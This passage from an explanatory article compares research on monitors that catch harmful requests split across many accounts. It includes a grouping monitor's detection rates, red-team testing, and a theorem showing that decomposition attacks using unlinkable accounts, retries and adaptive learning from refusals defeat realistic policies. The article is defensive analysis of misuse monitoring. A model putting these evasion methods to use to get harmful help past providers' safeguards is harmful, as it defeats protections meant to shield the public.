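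The main test used simulated cyberattacks in which AI agents worked through separate accounts. The researchers hid these among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, mostly from records of coding and web-browsing agents. Recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
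|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping, more sensitive | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, more sensitive | 85% | 9.0% |

The grouping monitor also acted about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the paper's measure of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Earlier detection matters in a cyberattack because the later steps usually do the most damage.

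Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and that their monitor does not solve distributed misuse. A real service could have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. False alarms would also prevent a provider from banning people based on the monitor alone. At a rate of 1.5% per conversation, a harmless user has about a 77% chance of at least one refusal in 100 conversations, if refusals are independent. Some of these false alarms result from the test's deliberately strict policy. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

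Recall is also different from the chance of stopping a campaign. At the less sensitive setting, about a third of campaigns had no requests refused. The others had at least one refused, but a refusal stops only that request. If the actor can try again from another account, the campaign may still succeed.

Over two months, six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attempts against successive versions of the monitor. The exercise showed that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar ones across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the flag rate soon stopped rising as the conversation grew.

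*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that clustering-based monitors cut the success of two standard automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but didn't stop searches adapted to them.

### When harmless users ask for the same things

A group of similar requests may come from one campaign or from a dozen unrelated people with the same problem. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out how well any monitor could perform if it could not tell these two cases apart.

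In this setting, a harmful project needs several answers, each of which is acceptable alone and is also requested by harmless customers. The actor gets the answers through accounts that the provider can't link, then combines them elsewhere. The provider can search all past requests with unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer would make possible, but it can't see who ends up holding which answers.

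Suppose a harmful task requires three answers, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts might belong to one actor, who now has all three answers, or to three strangers, none of whom has enough to do harm. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records must treat the cases alike. A better classifier can't distinguish them, and neither can inspecting draft answers or the model's internal activity, because all of these methods rely on the same records.

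Their first theorem gives the least harm a provider can achieve for a given number of false blocks. Let B be the average number of harmless requests for these answers that the provider blocks during one campaign. Let D be the smallest number it would have to block to be certain of stopping the campaign. If the actor tries only once for each answer, then

attack success ≥ 1 − B/D

Suppose that during a campaign, 50 harmless customers ask for the first of three answers, 20 for the second and 10 for the third. The provider needs to withhold only one answer, and withholding the third affects the fewest harmless customers. To be certain that the actor doesn't get it, the provider must also refuse those ten customers, so D is 10. If the provider is willing to refuse only one harmless customer per campaign on average, B is 1 and the campaign succeeds at least 90% of the time.

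The bound holds because the actor's request looks just like the ten others. A rule with a 10% chance of blocking the actor must have the same chance of blocking each harmless customer, so it blocks one of them on average. The provider can achieve the bound by secretly choosing one campaign in ten at random, refusing everyone who asks for the third answer in that campaign, and refusing nobody in the other nine. If the provider protects against several projects, D is the sum of the smallest numbers for each project, and the bound applies to the project the provider stops least often.

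### What retries change

Suppose anyone the provider refuses can try again, up to five tries in total. To withhold the third answer, the provider must refuse the same person five times, so withholding it from one harmless customer takes five false blocks. If the provider still refuses one harmless request in 80, as in the example, the minimum attack success rate under the second theorem rises from 90% with one try to 95% with two and 98% with five.

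This increase depends on how the provider counts harm to its customers. If it counts only people who never get their answer, the minimum stays at 90% however many tries it allows. But it then has to refuse them every time they come back.

An actor can learn from refusals which requests get through, but the provider learns much less because it doesn't find out whether the person it refused was the actor or a harmless customer. After refusing a programming question, for example, it rarely discovers what the person would have done with the answer. A bank that blocks a card payment, by contrast, can ask the customer whether the purchase was genuine and use the reply to improve its checks.

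If every needed answer has some chance of getting through, and each try is independent of the others, an actor who keeps trying will eventually collect them all. The same is true whenever refusals never lead to a ban.

### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly. The tasks require 365 separate pieces of functionality, about four per task. The researchers generated 11,393 matched harmless requests, which ask for the same pieces in innocent contexts, and ran automated tests to confirm that the answers provided them. They also used a large collection of ordinary chatbot requests.

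A policy was within the limits if it blocked no more than 1% of the matched requests and no more than 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The ten policies included no defence at all, simple classifiers, adaptations of published monitors and one policy that knew exactly what each request would provide. Some tasks served to train and calibrate the defences. On the 21 tasks kept for the main evaluation, the results for a single try were as follows:

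| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic policy within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Most protective realistic policy | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of requests, all users counted together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Reference that also sees who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

No provider could build the policy in the last row, but it shows the value of perfect linkage. Even a provider that knew exactly what each request provides could stop every attack only by refusing more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When the same policy counted each account separately, actors who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

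None of the ten policies was both effective and within the limits. On a separate set of tasks from 11 families new to the defences, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all attacks succeed by the second. Across 1,381 policy settings tested on these tasks, the median setting blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched harmless ones. In the original 100-request example from Greenblatt and Shlegeris, a harmful request was fifty times as likely as an ordinary one to reach an expert.

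The test could detect a good defence. In a more favourable setup, two of the policies stayed within the limits and held first-try attack success to 8.75% and zero. One retry raised both figures to almost 99%. In another experiment, an automated attacker that learned from refusals typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that didn't adapt.

### The assumptions that carry the result

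The result assumes that the provider can't link the accounts, that harmless users want the same answers, and that the actor loses nothing by retrying. Relaxing any of these assumptions can help the provider considerably.

Even partial information about accounts helps a provider block misuse. If harmless customers use accounts the provider already recognises and the actor uses new ones, the provider can refuse only the new accounts. Sun and colleagues calculate that this could stop every single-try attack while blocking about 0.8% of matched harmless requests. If harmless customers also use new accounts, the share blocked rises to 17.5%. Much of the advantage disappears when the actor can retry without penalty. With false blocks limited to 1%, attack success rises to 37% after two tries and 92% after sixteen, even when harmless customers use recognised accounts.

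The number of harmless people who want the same answers matters just as much. When the test had only one matched harmless request for each attack request, one policy held attack success to 40% on the first try, but this rose to 84% after five. The researchers generated the matched requests, so the study doesn't show how common such requests are in real traffic. Many programmers probably want the same functions as a hacker, but few people may need some of the answers required for a biological weapon. If only one harmless customer wants the rarest necessary answer, D is 1, and the provider can stop the campaign while refusing only one harmless person. If it has already checked who that customer is, it may not have to refuse anyone harmless.

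The tasks were also short campaigns, which are hard to stop even under ordinary bans. The theorems are less discouraging for longer ones, because the provider can choose which of many answers to withhold. Suppose harmless customers want each necessary answer equally often, and the provider blocks 1% of their requests. An ideal provider could then hold attack success to these levels:

| Answers needed | One try each | Two tries | Five tries |
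|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 80% |

If a project needs 100 answers and a provider knows the full list, the provider can pick one answer and refuse everyone who asks for it. That blocks 1% of the matched harmless requests and stops every campaign in which the actor tries only once. The bottom row therefore depends almost entirely on whether refused people can retry. It also depends on the actor being unable to get the missing answer elsewhere. A provider is unlikely to know the full list for a project it hasn't seen before.

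A provider could discourage retries by charging a fee, limiting requests or extending a ban to the actor's other accounts. Suppose 1% of requests for sensitive answers lead to a permanent ban, and the provider can't tell the actor from other customers. A harmless customer who needs one such answer has a 1% chance of a ban, while an actor who needs 100 has a 63% chance of a ban before getting them all. The actor is at greater risk only because all the requests count against one person. This policy would be cruel, since nearly everyone it banned would be innocent, but it shows that linking accounts can protect a service even when the provider can't infer intent from any single request.

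### Why the studies conflict less than they seem to

Brown and colleagues found that a grouping monitor catches most campaigns spread across accounts, while Sun and colleagues found that no policy stops such campaigns within acceptable limits. The results are compatible because the teams made different assumptions about what a provider can recognise and what happens after a refusal.

In the grouping monitor's main test, the harmless traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web browsing, so requests from one attack could stand out by their content. The later study added harmless requests for the same things the attacks asked for. The earlier test also counted a campaign as caught after one refusal, whereas the later one let the actor try again without penalty. The grouping monitor refused something in at least 1.5% of harmless conversations at the settings reported here, while the later study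 allowed a policy to block only 0.5% of ordinary requests. The first rate is per conversation and the second is per request, but the later limit is clearly stricter.

Sun and colleagues included an adaptation of the grouping monitor among their ten policies, and every attack succeeded against it. This is weak evidence about the original monitor, because the adaptation used a judge much smaller than the best available models, and calibrating it to the limits on false blocks produced a threshold at which it blocked nothing.

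Cybercrime on a general-purpose service probably fits the later study's assumptions better than biological misuse on a service with identity checks. Many harmless programmers ask questions similar to a cybercriminal's, and accounts are often easy to replace. Fewer people need the most sensitive biological answers, the provider can examine those who do, and a banned actor may struggle to return. Grouping could flag suspicious activity for a reviewer in both cases, but the reviewer would still need evidence from outside the conversations to establish that several accounts belong to one person.

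Collecting that evidence reduces customers' privacy. A grouping monitor has to store and compare requests from unrelated customers, which conflicts with promises to some businesses not to retain their traffic. Identity checks also reduce privacy, but Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. Such a credential could let someone prove that they hold only one account without telling the AI company who they are, although the issuer would still have to check that nobody received two.
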